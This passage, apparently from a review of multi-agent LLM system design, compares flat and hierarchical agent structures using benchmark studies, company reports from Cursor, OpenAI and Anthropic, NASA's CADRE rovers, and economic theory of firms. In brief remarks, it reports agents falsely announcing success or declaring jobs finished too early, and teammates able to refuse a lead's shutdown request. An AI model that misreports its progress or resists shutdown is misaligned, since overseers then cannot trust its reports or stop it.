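Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, covered a wider range of tasks. They ran 260 combinations of structure, model and benchmark, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Besides a single agent, they tested four kinds of group:

- In an independent group, agents work alone and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them.
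- In a central group, a coordinator divides the work, checks the results and combines them. The workers don't talk to one another.
- In a decentralised group, all agents debate in rounds until they reach a consensus.
- In a hybrid group, a coordinator directs the workers, which can also exchange some messages directly.

Averaged over the models, the percentages of tasks completed on four of the benchmarks were:

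| Task | One agent | Independent | Central | Decentralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 55 | 63.1 | 60.9 | 60.4 |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | 56 | 62.1 | 66.4 | 62.1 |
| Repairing software | 52.2 | 44.4 | 50.6 | 49.4 | 51.1 |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8 | 17.0 | 28.2 | 33.2 | 34.6 |

In relative terms, the central group did 80.8 per cent better than one agent on financial analysis, while the groups did 39 to 70 per cent worse on crafting. Judging from the agents' logs, this was probably because financial analysis was easier to divide. One worker could study news and regulation, another the company's filings and a third its operations. A single agent could finish a crafting task in three steps, by looking up the recipe, placing the ingredients and making the item. A central group assigned the recipe to one worker and had a second check an inventory that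 everyone could already see, so only the third did necessary work.

On web searches, decentralised groups did 9.2 per cent better than a single agent, centralised groups did about the same, and independent groups did 35 per cent worse. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, independent groups did as well as a single agent and centralised groups did 19 per cent worse.

The task had a much larger effect than the choice among the three structures with communication. In each row of the table, the central, decentralised and hybrid groups are within seven points of one another, but across rows they range from 28 points above a single agent to 29 points below. The independent groups, which had no vote or other way to catch mistakes, did worse than the other groups in every row and worse than the single agent in every row except the first.

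Kim and colleagues estimate that errors multiply 17.2-fold in independent groups and 4.4-fold in centralised ones. These figures are estimates of extra work, based on the agents' logs. The share of tasks that fail rises by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3.

### What the hybrid added

Hybrid groups did no better overall than the simpler ones. They succeeded 45.2 per cent of the time, compared with 46.3 per cent for central groups and 47.7 per cent for decentralised ones. They needed 44.3 turns per task, while central groups needed 27.7, decentralised groups 26.1 and a single agent 7.2. Coordination failures, such as misunderstood messages and conflicting assignments, affected 12.4 per cent of their work, compared with 1.8 per cent in central groups and 3.2 per cent in decentralised ones.

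A mixed structure can save tokens, as LATTE did. It combines a lead with some freedom for workers, and its shared task graph replaces many messages. Kim and colleagues' hybrid instead adds direct messages to everything the coordinator already does.

It is unclear whether the structures had equal token budgets. Kim and colleagues state that every structure had the same number of reasoning tokens, 4,800 per trial on average. They also report that a single agent achieved about three times as many successes per token as a central group, although the two succeeded almost equally often. The central groups must therefore have used about three times as many tokens. If budgets were equal, the groups may have failed at crafting because each agent had too few tokens to reason with, as Kim and colleagues argue, but the case against the groups is stronger if they used more tokens.

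Kim and colleagues also propose, as a rule of thumb, that extra agents tend to do harm once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. On the two benchmarks they added last, 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark fitted this rule. The averages include exceptions, such as the decentralised group's gain on office tasks. The evidence for a general threshold is also weaker than they suggest. When they allowed for results from the same benchmark being related, the declining benefit of extra agents was not significant. The effect that remained significant was that groups do better on tasks where a single agent does better.

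In central groups that searched the web, strong workers under a weak coordinator did better than weak workers under a strong one, in all three model families. Żywot and colleagues had found that the coordinator mattered more. The comparison was between one coordinator and several workers, so the coordinator could still matter more than any single worker. But on tasks like this, a designer with only a few strong models might do better to keep them as workers than to promote one to coordinator.

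### Changing structure from phase to phase

All the structures so far keep the same rules from start to finish. Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *The New Science of Managing Agents*, tested one that changes during the job. They propose a field called Agent Management Science, which would adapt research on human organisations to AI agents, and began with research-level mathematics. Their test used GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 of the hardest problems in a collection called ArXivMath:

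| Arrangement | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Independent agents | 35% |
| A team of four | 57% |
| An organisation with phases | 78% |

Collaborating agents tend to settle too early on one line of reasoning, which Lattimer and colleagues call an "idea basin". In their phased organisation, agents first explore alternatives so that the group has varied ideas, and a team then checks each promising answer.

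The percentages correspond to 8, 13 and 18 problems. The gap between the first and the last is large, but the phased organisation beat the team by only five problems. If two equally good arrangements differed on five problems, one of them would do better on all five about 6 per cent of the time. A fair comparison also requires similar amounts of computing power, because exploring alternatives and checking answers both take extra model calls.

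In a second test, on the ProgramLab benchmark, Lattimer and colleagues arranged the same ten agents either as one group or as separate teams. The better arrangement gained up to 13 points, and which one was better depended on the task. Horling and Lesser had reached the same conclusion about older agents, and management researchers call this idea contingency theory.

Changing structure by phase is a limited form of mobility. The agents' links and duties change during the job according to a plan, so no agent has to earn a promotion or win an election, and nobody has to measure merit. However, the designer has to know in advance which phases the job will have.

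### Why the results conflict

The Leiden hierarchy used 50% more tokens than its flat team, while OrgAgent's used 50% to 80% fewer. The results differ mainly because the flat teams worked differently. In the Leiden flat team, each worker acted once, in a fixed order, much as in Dochkina's Sequential protocol. In OrgAgent's, seven agents discussed every question, often repeatedly. A manager increases token use when it sends work back and reduces it when it keeps unneeded agents out of a discussion.

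How easily work can be checked explains much of the disagreement about quality. The clearest evidence is in *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Zou, 2026), which tested teams that learn from earlier jobs how to organise their roles and discussions. On five mathematics and physics benchmarks, the teams averaged 66.7 per cent, compared with 48.8 for their strongest member and 58.7 for that member when given as much computing power as the team. Over eight benchmarks, the teams' lead over their strongest member closely followed how well they could tell correct reasoning from incorrect (rank correlation 0.90).

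These teams organised themselves, so the finding is about teamwork, not specifically about managers. Recognising a correct answer may not be enough, because Pappu and colleagues' teams fell short of their best member even on mathematics problems, where good reasoning should be relatively easy to recognise. A group also needs a procedure that makes its members act on the result of a check, such as a manager that can reject failed work or software that blocks a change until it passes the tests.

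Agachan and colleagues suggest an experiment that would help separate these explanations. Some revisions would follow a failed check and others a manager's opinion, and in another version equals would negotiate without authority over each other. If a manager's order and an equal's request led to the same improvement after the same failed check, the check would explain the improvement.

Some results depend on which model the agents use, but not simply on how strong it is. In DESBench, the holarchy failed with GPT-5.4 but worked with Gemini-3-Flash. In OrgAgent, the hierarchy more than doubled the smallest model's score on MuSiQue but lowered its score on MuSR. A model's strength may matter more for whether extra agents help. In *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Sander, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested groups of one, three, five and seven agents on Terminal-Bench. Adding agents helped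 only if the underlying model was capable enough. Groups of five did best, and groups of seven did worse, partly because they ran out of time.

Kim and colleagues had found little or no benefit from groups on the same benchmark. The results may differ because Sander and colleagues' agents took turns, and a tester had the authority to run the program and return it to the agent that wrote it. Budget may also explain the difference, since costs in Sander and colleagues' experiment rose roughly in line with the number of agents, whereas Kim and colleagues tried to keep costs equal.

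Authority may also help when agents serve different people. Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, simulated users who shared something, such as a computing budget or a group food order. In all four settings, one agent that served everyone did better than a separate agent for each user. When the agents shared a budget, a designated leader and clearly stated priorities improved the results. For the food order, a software rule that prevented agents from placing the order before reading their messages worked well.

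Budget matters most when teams are compared with a single agent, and newer models have made single agents harder to beat. In Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each built software alone and as a lead agent with subagents, at medium and maximum reasoning effort. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, and the difference in score was statistically significant in only one of the four settings, GPT 6 Sol at medium effort. A designer should therefore find out what one agent can do with the same money and more time to reason before choosing between a hierarchy and a flat team.

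## What large working systems have used

Most accounts of large working systems come from the companies that built them, which rarely compare two designs on the same job or publish their failures. Nearly all the accounts are about software or mathematics, where a program can test the result, so the same structures may do worse on work that is harder to check.

### Cursor's flat team

Cursor, which makes programming tools, wanted to know whether ten times as much computing power could produce about ten times as much useful work on one large program. It tested this by having agents build a web browser from scratch. A single agent lost track of the work and kept announcing success too early, so Cursor tried a group of agents.

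Cursor's first group of agents were all equals, Wilson Lin wrote in the company's January 2026 post *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. Each agent read a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and recorded its progress. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, so that no two agents could claim the same task. But agents held locks for too long, forgot to release them or changed the file without locking it. Even when the locks worked, twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting. Lin's later post, *Towards self-driving codebases*, says they slowed to the output of one to three and that more prompting didn't help.

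Cursor then removed the locks. Any agent could read the file at any time, and the software rejected a change if the file had been updated since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but the agents still avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for a whole feature.

The waiting is weak evidence against equality, since a group with a leader would also slow down if every member had to lock the same file. Better evidence for a hierarchy is that the agents still avoided hard tasks without the locks. Yet Zhan and colleagues' flat teams kept improving up to 1,024 agents. Those agents merged their work through version-control software instead of editing one shared plan, and they could run a finished copy of the program they were rebuilding. Either difference might explain why they made progress and Cursor's agents didn't.

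### Planners that create more planners

Cursor next tried three designs with a chain of command:

| Design | Who plans | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Planner, executor, workers and judge | The planner writes a full plan, and the executor gives tasks to workers | The slowest worker held up each round, and the plan couldn't adapt until the next |
| Continuous executor and workers | The executor plans as it goes | The executor did work itself, created too few tasks and declared the job finished too early |
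| Planners, subplanners and workers | Each planner owns one part of the job | Cursor kept this design |

In the first design, the judge decided after each round whether the group should continue. Cursor left the judge out of the second design to keep it simple. The executor then had to plan, explore, create tasks, check on workers, review and merge their code, and decide when the job was done. Lin concluded that the executor had too many duties at once.

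In the last design, a root planner is responsible for the whole job and writes no code. If part of the job needs its own planning, the planner creates a subplanner and gives it full responsibility for that part. Subplanners can create their own subplanners. Workers pick up tasks, complete them in their own copies of the program, and send back reports that include any concerns or changes of approach. The planner can revise its plan after each report.

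Authority in this system runs from the top down, but nobody fixes the number of levels or planners in advance. Planners don't know which worker has picked up which task, and workers don't communicate with one another. Lin wrote in January that the right amount of structure was "somewhere in the middle", because too little led to conflicts and duplicated work, while too much made the system fragile.

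Cursor also dropped two kinds of central control. One was the integrator, an agent that checked and merged every worker's changes and became a bottleneck with hundreds of workers. The other was a rule that every change had to be free of errors, which meant one small mistake could stop the whole group while many agents tried to fix it at once. Without these controls, the group made up to about 1,000 changes an hour and ran for a week without human help. Lin later conceded that the browser "fell far short of polished software".

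Agents rarely change position in these designs. When the job needs another planner, an existing planner creates one, so no worker has to be promoted. Cursor chooses the model for each position separately. It found that GPT-5.2 planned better than GPT-5.1-Codex, although OpenAI had trained the latter specifically for programming. This fits the worry that a good worker may make a poor coordinator, but GPT-5.2 was also the newer model.

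### Two versions on the same task

Later in 2026, Cursor compared its old system with a new one, in a test closer to a controlled experiment than most company reports. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin describes how both versions rebuilt the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual, with the same models and time limit. Cursor graded them with a test suite that it hadn't told the agents about.

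Both versions had planners and workers, but the new one had more rules for handling conflicts:

- When two agents' changes clash, a neutral agent merges them.
- Planners record design decisions in shared documents. If two decisions contradict each other, another agent reconciles them.
- An agent may change code outside its own task if it leaves a comment that explains why.

If the agent working on the invoice page changes how the database stores currencies, the price calculation no longer compiles, and the agent responsible for it finds the comment and adapts its code. The first agent has created work for the second without being its superior, much as the goalkeeper in MOISE+ could oblige its teammates to join an attack.

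After four hours, the new version had passed between 73 and 85 per cent of the tests, depending on the models, while the old version's results ranged from 11 to 77 per cent. For the runs with the model Grok 4.5, Lin also reports how well the agents coordinated:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Length of run | Stopped before two hours | Four hours |
| Conflicting changes | More than 70,000 | Fewer than 1,000 |
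| Conflicts in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate components of the program | 54 | 9 |

The old version's 54 components included three separate packages for SQL, the database query language, because planners had duplicated one another's work. With another pair of models, both versions eventually passed every test, but the old one needed 64,305 lines of code and the new one 9,908.

The comparison suggests that a hierarchy can work well or badly depending on its rules for conflicts. It can't show whether a hierarchy works better than a flat team, since neither version was flat. Cursor had also added reviewers, shared notes and its own version-control software, so the effect of any one rule is unknown. The results also leave out GPT-5.6 Sol. Lin had wanted to include it, but its runs got out of control and there was no time to adjust the prompts.

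Lin's view of merging also changed. In January, Lin considered the integrator unnecessary because workers could resolve conflicts themselves. In the later post, Lin writes that workers are bad at this and tend to overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own. The neutral agent does part of the integrator's former job, but it handles only the changes that conflict, so the rest don't have to go through it.

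### Temporary groups on a mathematics problem

OpenAI used temporary groups on a far larger scale to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. These equations describe how fluids flow, and the question was whether speeds in a smooth flow can grow without limit in a finite time. The agents proved that they can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that they found the proof in about 88 hours. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once.

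People made the main organisational decisions. They asked some groups to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. They also assigned groups to other famous problems and to some easier ones. After nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours, OpenAI decided to concentrate on Navier–Stokes. Its staff moved agents from the other problems, gave them that solution, and switched them to a newer version of the model when one became available.

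The staff also encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to collect the most useful findings from each group and share them with the others, including the group that succeeded. This resembles Lattimer and colleagues' phased organisation, in which agents first explored alternatives and then concentrated on promising ones. However, OpenAI's staff made at least some of their decisions in response to results. Since OpenAI controlled all the agents, it could regroup them without the problems of coalition stability described earlier.

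OpenAI didn't publish how the agents within a group divided the work or whether any had authority over others, and the few published figures allow only rough inferences. Agents working on the problem sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 48,000 tokens per message. They therefore probably spent most of their effort on their own work. A group of 10,000 agents contains about 50 million pairs. If each message had gone to a single agent, at least 94 per cent of those pairs would never have communicated directly. The agents must have either messaged many others at once or each communicated with only a small part of the group. These figures are consistent with a hierarchy, a set of smaller teams or a shared message board.

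The project shows that people can reorganise thousands of agents during a job and still get a result, but how much the organisation helped is unclear because the model was also much stronger than OpenAI's public ones. More than half of the effort's 300 billion tokens went to other problems, and OpenAI describes only two successes, so groups organised in similar ways may have failed elsewhere.

An agent can also form a temporary group itself. The Chinese model Kimi K2.5 can create and direct up to 100 subagents for one task, as the programmer Simon Willison notes. Its developers say this can be up to 4.5 times faster than using a single agent. The main agent chooses the size and make-up of the group and stays in charge throughout.

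### Replacing a leader on the Moon

NASA's Cooperative Autonomous Distributed Robotic Exploration (CADRE) is one of the few working systems with a detailed rule for replacing a leader. Its three lunar rovers and base station will explore an area together and map what lies below the surface. They run conventional planning software instead of language models. *Planning, scheduling, and execution on the Moon* (Rabideau, Dhamani and colleagues, 2025) describes how one of the four agents plans for the whole team and how another can take over.

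Every ten seconds, the agents agree on an "appointer", which chooses as leader the agent furthest from its heat and power limits. To avoid constant changes, a leader keeps its position unless its condition has changed a great deal. Because every agent carries the same planner, the best leader is the one with the most spare capacity, and past performance would not help in choosing one. A second agent, the "designated survivor", keeps a copy of the leader's information.

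Only the leader's planner is active. When the leader changes, the team has to avoid following two plans at once, so it goes through these steps:

1. The old leader's planner, if it still works, stops giving out tasks.
2. Every agent drops the tasks it hasn't started, carries out any necessary clean-up commands and waits for its running tasks to end.
3. Each agent sends the new leader an acknowledgement that it is ready.
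4. The new leader's planner becomes active once all participating agents have replied.

The new leader then makes a fresh plan from the current state of the rovers, so it doesn't need the old leader's plan. Rabideau and colleagues state that losing a leader causes at most ten seconds of idle time before planning resumes. A rover in the middle of a long task might delay the new leader for longer, although that rover wouldn't be idle.

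A rover can delay or reject a task that would break its limits, which protects it if the leader has outdated information. Rabideau and colleagues rejected a flatter alternative, in which every agent works out the same plan from shared information. NASA has used that method on spacecraft in Earth orbit, where communication is fairly predictable, but on the Moon, lost messages could leave the rovers with different information and therefore conflicting plans.

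The team of rovers has changed leaders successfully in tests on Earth, but not yet on the Moon. NASA plans to send the rovers on IM-3, a lander built by Intuitive Machines. Foust (2026) reported in October in *Dodging bullets and firing blanks* that the launch had been delayed until 2027, and NASA's *Moon Base* launch schedule lists it for early that year.

The same procedure would be harder to use with LLM agents. CADRE's leader plans from maps, positions and sensor readings, which software can copy to another agent every few seconds. Much of the information an LLM coordinator uses may exist only in its context window, so its successor could start without important parts of it unless the coordinator kept good notes. Still, LLM agents can hand over coordination without a designed procedure. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that about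 1,200 OpenAI agents formed an unplanned hierarchy whose first coordinator handed over to a successor.

### A lead and a shared task list in one product

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has an experimental feature that combines a lead agent with tasks that other agents can claim. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes the feature, which is off by default. The lead creates tasks and can assign them, or a teammate that finishes its work can claim the next one. As in LATTE's task graph, no agent can claim a task until the tasks it depends on are done. A file lock prevents two agents from claiming the same task. Claude Code's software seems to handle locking as part of each claim, whereas Cursor's agents had to operate their locks themselves.

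Teammates can message one another, and the user can instruct any of them directly. A teammate can therefore have two superiors, the lead and the user, as in a matrix organisation. The lead's authority is limited. A teammate can refuse the lead's request to shut down, but must give a reason. Some teammates must plan before they act, but the software approves their plans automatically, without the lead reading them. The user's authority is firmer, because teammates can't approve actions that need the user's permission or relay such an approval to one another.

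The first agent remains the lead for the whole session, nobody can promote a teammate to replace it, and teammates can't create teams of their own. Anthropic reports that teammates sometimes fail to mark a task as done, which blocks the tasks that depend on it. Leads sometimes start doing the work themselves or stop before the job is finished, as Cursor's continuous executor did. Cursor responded by creating planners that never write code, while Anthropic advises users to tell the lead to wait or keep going. Anthropic recommends starting with three to five teammates for most jobs, and using a single agent or ordinary subagents when tasks must be done in sequence.

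### How common each structure is

Hu (2026), in *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses*, classified 70 publicly available agent projects from a list fixed in March 2026:

| Structure | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One agent only | 21 | 30.0% |
| A coordinator with specialised workers | 13 | 18.6% |
| Delegation through tool calls | 12 | 17.1% |
| Several levels of delegation | 9 | 12.9% |
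| Simple creation of extra agents | 5 | 7.1% |
| Agents that respond to events, with no central coordinator | 5 | 7.1% |
| A decentralised group | 4 | 5.7% |
| A fixed sequence of stages | 1 | 1.4% |

One agent creates or directs others in 39 of the 49 projects with several agents (80 per cent). Only nine coordinate their agents without a centre. These figures give an experiment with a few users the same weight as a product with millions. All but three of the projects are open source, so companies' private systems may differ.

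Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, examined the source code of eleven programming agents. In eight of them, an agent can create workers and give them tasks, and a ninth can do so with an extension. Barbaste and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that separate developers arrived at the same solution. But they also found a good deal of copying. For example, the delegation tool in OpenHands closely resembles Claude Code's. The eight systems are therefore weaker evidence than eight independent choices would be.

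Many of these hierarchies are shallow. In Mistral Vibe and Hermes, two of the eleven systems, workers can't create further workers by default. Hu found that several projects that seemed to allow deep chains of delegation limited their depth. The boundaries between categories are uncertain. Hu classes OpenHands as a system without a central coordinator, while Barbaste and colleagues describe parent agents in it that delegate to children. OpenHands had replaced its older method of delegation, so the two studies may have examined different versions.

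Companies that put agents to work often give them less freedom than any of these structures would allow. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) examined 20 deployed systems closely, and in 16 of them people had defined the sequence of tasks in advance. Only one system explored freely, in an isolated test environment. In a wider survey, 68 per cent of deployed agents took fewer than ten steps before a person intervened. These figures include single agents, so they don't show how common hierarchies are, and they may be out of date now that agents can work alone for much longer.

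The companies chose fixed sequences mainly for control and reliability. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) similarly suggests that hierarchies are popular because they make it clearer which agent is responsible for a result and easier to undo its work, while groups of equals are harder to audit. A company might therefore choose a hierarchy even if a flat team did the job equally well.

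## Arguments about which structures will prevail

People who forecast that one structure will prevail may mean that it will do the work best, or that companies and regulators will accept it. The two forecasts can differ because companies also choose structures for control. Nearly all the arguments began as theories about human firms.

### The case for markets

Coase (1937) argued in *The Nature of the Firm* that firms exist, even though markets allocate work well, because buyers in a market bear the costs of discovering prices and of negotiating and enforcing contracts, now called transaction costs. A firm avoids these costs by having a manager assign the work, but managing has costs too. The firm therefore stops growing when organising one more task internally would cost as much as buying it.

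Malone, Yates and Benjamin predicted in *Electronic Markets and Electronic Hierarchies* (1986; full version 1987) that information technology would shift work from firms to markets. In a market, many buyers share the same suppliers, so less capacity sits idle and production is cheaper. Coordination costs more, however, because buyers have to compare suppliers and guard against dishonest ones. Cheaper communication lowers coordination costs in both firms and markets, but it helps markets more because their coordination costs are higher.

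Suppose a company can do a job itself or buy it. In this invented example, each sum adds the cost of production to the cost of coordination:

| Coordination costs | Do it in-house | Buy it |
|---|---|---|
| At first | 100 + 10 = 110 | 96 + 16 = 112 |
| Fall by half for both | 100 + 5 = 105 | 96 + 8 = 104 |
| Fall by half in the market and by four fifths in-house | 100 + 2 = 102 | 96 + 8 = 104 |

When the costs of coordinating within a firm and through a market both halve, buying becomes cheaper than making, even though market coordination still costs more. Malone and colleagues gave the real example of airline reservation systems, which raised the share of bookings made through travel agents from 35 to 70 per cent. They expected firms to keep an advantage over markets for products that are complex to describe or tailored to one buyer. They also imagined "automated buyers' agents" that would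 choose flights according to a traveller's own rules.

Malone's own model leads to a less simple forecast. *A Formal Model of Organizational Structure* (Malone, 1986) cites a sample of American firms in which the share organised by function, such as sales or manufacturing, fell from about 60 to 10 per cent between 1950 and 1970, while the share organised by product rose from about 20 to 75 per cent. Malone suggests that firms changed because product divisions need less coordination, and that cheaper coordination could reverse the change. Firms that care most about production costs would return to central departments, while those that need flexibility would become more like markets. He thought it perhaps more likely that market methods would spread inside large firms, with "many shifting project teams". These teams resemble the temporary groups of agents described earlier.

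In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues apply Coase's argument to AI agents, which can search, negotiate and write contracts at very low cost. People stop bargaining because their time is scarce, but an agent can hold many negotiations at once, and could start negotiating in January 2026 for a summer 2027 rental. *Going Headless?* (2026) makes a similar argument about specialised AI products. Customers used to buy a complete package because connecting separate components was too much work, but an agent can now connect them.

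Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, expect trade between agents to develop by default as people and companies deploy them. In one of their examples, two assistants want the same holiday accommodation for their users. One gives way, and the other pays it in a virtual currency, which the first can spend on a more important request later. Tomašev and colleagues warn that such markets, if left alone, could crash suddenly, as the stock market did in the "flash crash" of 2010, and could give richer users better deals because their agents are more capable.

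### Costs that remain when search is cheap

Easier search can also create problems. Shahidi and colleagues note that if agents can apply for jobs with almost no effort, employers may receive too many applications to choose well. Sellers may also make their prices harder to compare, and one owner may pose as many buyers. Economists once expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, and it largely didn't, which is a reason to be cautious about the new forecast.

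Checking quality may remain expensive, although Shahidi and colleagues include monitoring among the tasks agents can do cheaply. Their claim is plausible for terms software can test, such as a delivery date, but less so for the quality of a manual. A buyer may not know whether its own agent found the best offer, as MIT IDE's *How AI agents for commerce could shape future markets* points out.

*The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) concludes that organisations should check AI-generated content themselves instead of paying others to do it. It relies on the economist Oliver Williamson, who extended Coase's theory and held that firms have the advantage when a transaction is uncertain and requires investments that are useful only with one partner. The paper argues that checking AI content has both features and also recurs constantly.

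Other costs arise wherever agents pass work to one another. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) represents them as a weighted sum of six items: tokens and delay, handoffs, information lost in summaries, shifts in meaning, verification, and governance. These costs also arise between agents with the same owner, so they are more a reason to use fewer agents than to prefer firms to markets.

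Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, think markets can overcome much of this through a shared standard. Each supplier would then connect only once, whereas without a standard every pair of suppliers may need its own connection. They predict an "hourglass", with a personalised interface at the top, a thin standard in the middle and many competing specialist agents at the bottom. Klein and Wieczorek founded a company that builds infrastructure for such systems, but they state clearly that their forecast holds only if the cost of checking a job grows more slowly than the number of suppliers involved.

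That condition is hard to meet when any supplier's work can break any other's, because a job with four suppliers then requires six pairwise checks and one with 16 requires 120. The standard would remove the rapid growth in connections, but the number of checks would grow just as rapidly. The condition is easier to meet when suppliers' parts are independent and the same tests work for many jobs.

Assigning blame is also harder when the agents belong to different firms. Suppose three companies' agents handle the database, the price calculation and the invoice page, and a customer receives a wrong bill. Each company can blame another. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) notes that the buyer may have to answer for the result whichever seller produced it, while another organisation holds the evidence needed to defend that result.

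### How the same argument can favour large firms

Agents also lower the cost of coordination inside firms. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) argue that this could concentrate production in a few large firms. People are hard to coordinate because they can't communicate everything they know, and because most dislike work, so managers have to monitor them. Agents can exchange information almost instantly, and designers can at least try to remove any motive to shirk. A large firm could also learn from all its agents' work and copy each improvement to every agent. If coordination costs fall faster inside firms than in markets, as in the last row of the table, work stays inside firms.

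The direction of Coase's argument therefore depends on which costs fall faster, and none of these authors measures that. A 2025 analysis in *California Management Review*, cited in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), takes the middle position that agents will change the boundaries of firms without removing the reason for having them.

For LLM agents, the market's production advantage may also be smaller than Malone and colleagues assumed. A company that rents a model from a cloud provider already shares computing capacity with the provider's other customers, even if one coordinator commands all the company's agents. An outside agent is then worth hiring mainly if it has something the company can't copy, such as private data, a licence or access to another firm's systems.

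Markets therefore make most sense between agents with different owners. When one owner runs all the agents, bidding is worthwhile only if it improves the assignment of tasks enough to justify its overhead. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) makes this point about a single AI system, arguing that if every part competed for work, the system would use much of its computing power to evaluate the parts and update their allocations.

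### The case for hierarchy

The simplest argument for hierarchy is that it needs fewer communication links. Among n agents there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might communicate, while a tree connects them all with n − 1 links. With 10 agents, that is 45 pairs and 9 links, and with 1,000 it is 499,500 pairs and 999 links. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that coordination overhead in simple decentralised designs grows with the square of the number of agents.

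This comparison is less favourable to hierarchy once other flat structures are considered. A flat team doesn't have to link every pair of agents, and a shared message board also needs only one link per agent. Malone describes a market that reduces links in a similar way. If 20 buyers each contact 50 sellers directly, they need 1,000 links, but a broker reduces this to 70. Neither the board nor the broker gives orders, so the lower number of links is a reason to have a central point of contact but little reason to give that contact authority.

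A tree also spreads the load. If each manager has ten subordinates, four levels can hold 1,111 agents, and none has more than 11 links. This matters more when the central point is an LLM with a limited context window than when it is a database. But a message between workers in different branches may have to cross six links. If each link damaged 2 per cent of messages, the loss that Anchan and Sen assumed for a handoff in their illustration, about 11 per cent of those crossing six links would arrive damaged.

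Herbert Simon, who studied how organisations make decisions, gave a deeper argument in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, build watches of 1,000 parts, and an unfinished assembly falls apart whenever the telephone interrupts them. Tempus builds each watch in one go. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, then combines these in tens, for 111 assemblies in total. If interruptions come once per 100 parts on average, Tempus has to fit about 2.3 million parts for each finished watch, and Hora about 1,200.

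Simon's other example is a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. Someone who can test only complete combinations needs about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at the right setting, the average falls to 500. This works only if it is possible to tell that one part is right before the others are finished, as when a price calculation has its own tests.

Many real problems are nearly separable in this way. *Chapter 8*, the University of Colorado's course notes on Simon's paper, defines such systems as those whose parts interact weakly but not negligibly. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) applies Simon's reasoning to LLM agents, whose context windows limit how much of a problem they can consider at once, much as limited attention limits people.

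But by "hierarchy" Simon meant parts nested within larger parts. Augier and Simon wrote in 2000, in a passage quoted in Athenarium's *Stacking dolls, hierarchies, and complex systems*, that the word did not refer to "internal relations of power or authority". Hora's method would work just as well if ten equal partners built the subassemblies. Simon's argument is therefore a good reason to divide a job into layers, but putting one agent in command of the others requires a further reason, such as a conflict between parts that the agents can't settle themselves.

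### Someone to answer for spending and access

Companies and regulators may want a hierarchy because they need to know who is responsible when an agent spends money or uses a protected system. Hadfield and Koh discuss requiring every agent that enters a contract to have a registered person or company legally accountable for its actions. They note that this could be difficult because the law rarely holds people liable for events they could neither foresee nor control, and an agent with a very general instruction may do many unforeseeable things. An alternative is to let agents be sued in their own name, which would require them to hold assets that a court could seize.

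Some law already points towards human responsibility. Shahidi and colleagues note that the European Union's 2024 directive on product liability covers software and its later updates. But it is still unsettled whether the user who delegates a decision or the firm that supplies the agent should pay for a mistake.

The MIT professor Paul Cheek proposes a new kind of organisational chart for companies. It would show which employees and agents have access to which systems, who may spend from which budget, and who has to be consulted. Stoller (2026) reports in *Here's what the AI-native org chart could look like* that Cheek has built a prototype but hasn't yet found a company that uses such a chart.

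A flat team could fit on that chart, with each agent having a spending limit enforced by software and a named employee who answers for it. Accountability therefore requires a link from every agent to a person, but not necessarily a chain of command among the agents. Such a chain can still make it easier to trace who approved what.

Regulators could also favour markets, but only supervised ones. Hadfield and Koh suggest that governments may license agents for fields such as law and finance, or allow some to trade only on approved platforms. These rules would affect which structures companies use even if they made no difference to how well the agents work.

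### The case for mixed forms

Early management writers looked for principles that suited every organisation, such as Henri Fayol's rule that each person should have exactly one boss. Contingency theory, developed in the mid-twentieth century, holds that the best structure depends on conditions, which in Malone's summary of the research include the type of production, how stable the environment is, and how tasks depend on one another.

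James Thompson distinguished three kinds of dependence between tasks, all of which can occur in the invoicing job. Agents that share only a token budget have pooled dependence, and a spending rule may be enough. A tester that waits for finished code has sequential dependence, which needs a plan or a task graph. If the database and the price calculation keep changing in response to each other, their dependence is reciprocal, so either their agents need to talk often or one agent should do both. A large job usually contains all three kinds, which is the main argument for a mixed structure.

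Contingency theory is useful only if it predicts which structure will perform best, since "it depends" can explain any result after the fact. Kim and colleagues built a statistical model to make such predictions from features of the task and measurements of coordination. It identified the best structure in 87 per cent of cases not used to fit it. It was much worse at predicting how well a structure would perform, explaining about 37 per cent of the variation. On the four benchmarks described earlier, their three structures with communication were also within seven points of one another, so a wrong choice among them would often have made little difference.

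With LLM agents, the choice of structure also depends on how the agents respond to authority, a condition the older theories left out. Agachan and colleagues point out that earlier researchers on multi-agent systems didn't have to consider this. An LLM that softens its claims whenever a manager criticises them might need a different structure from one that corrects the error, even for the same task.

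### Less structure or fewer colleagues

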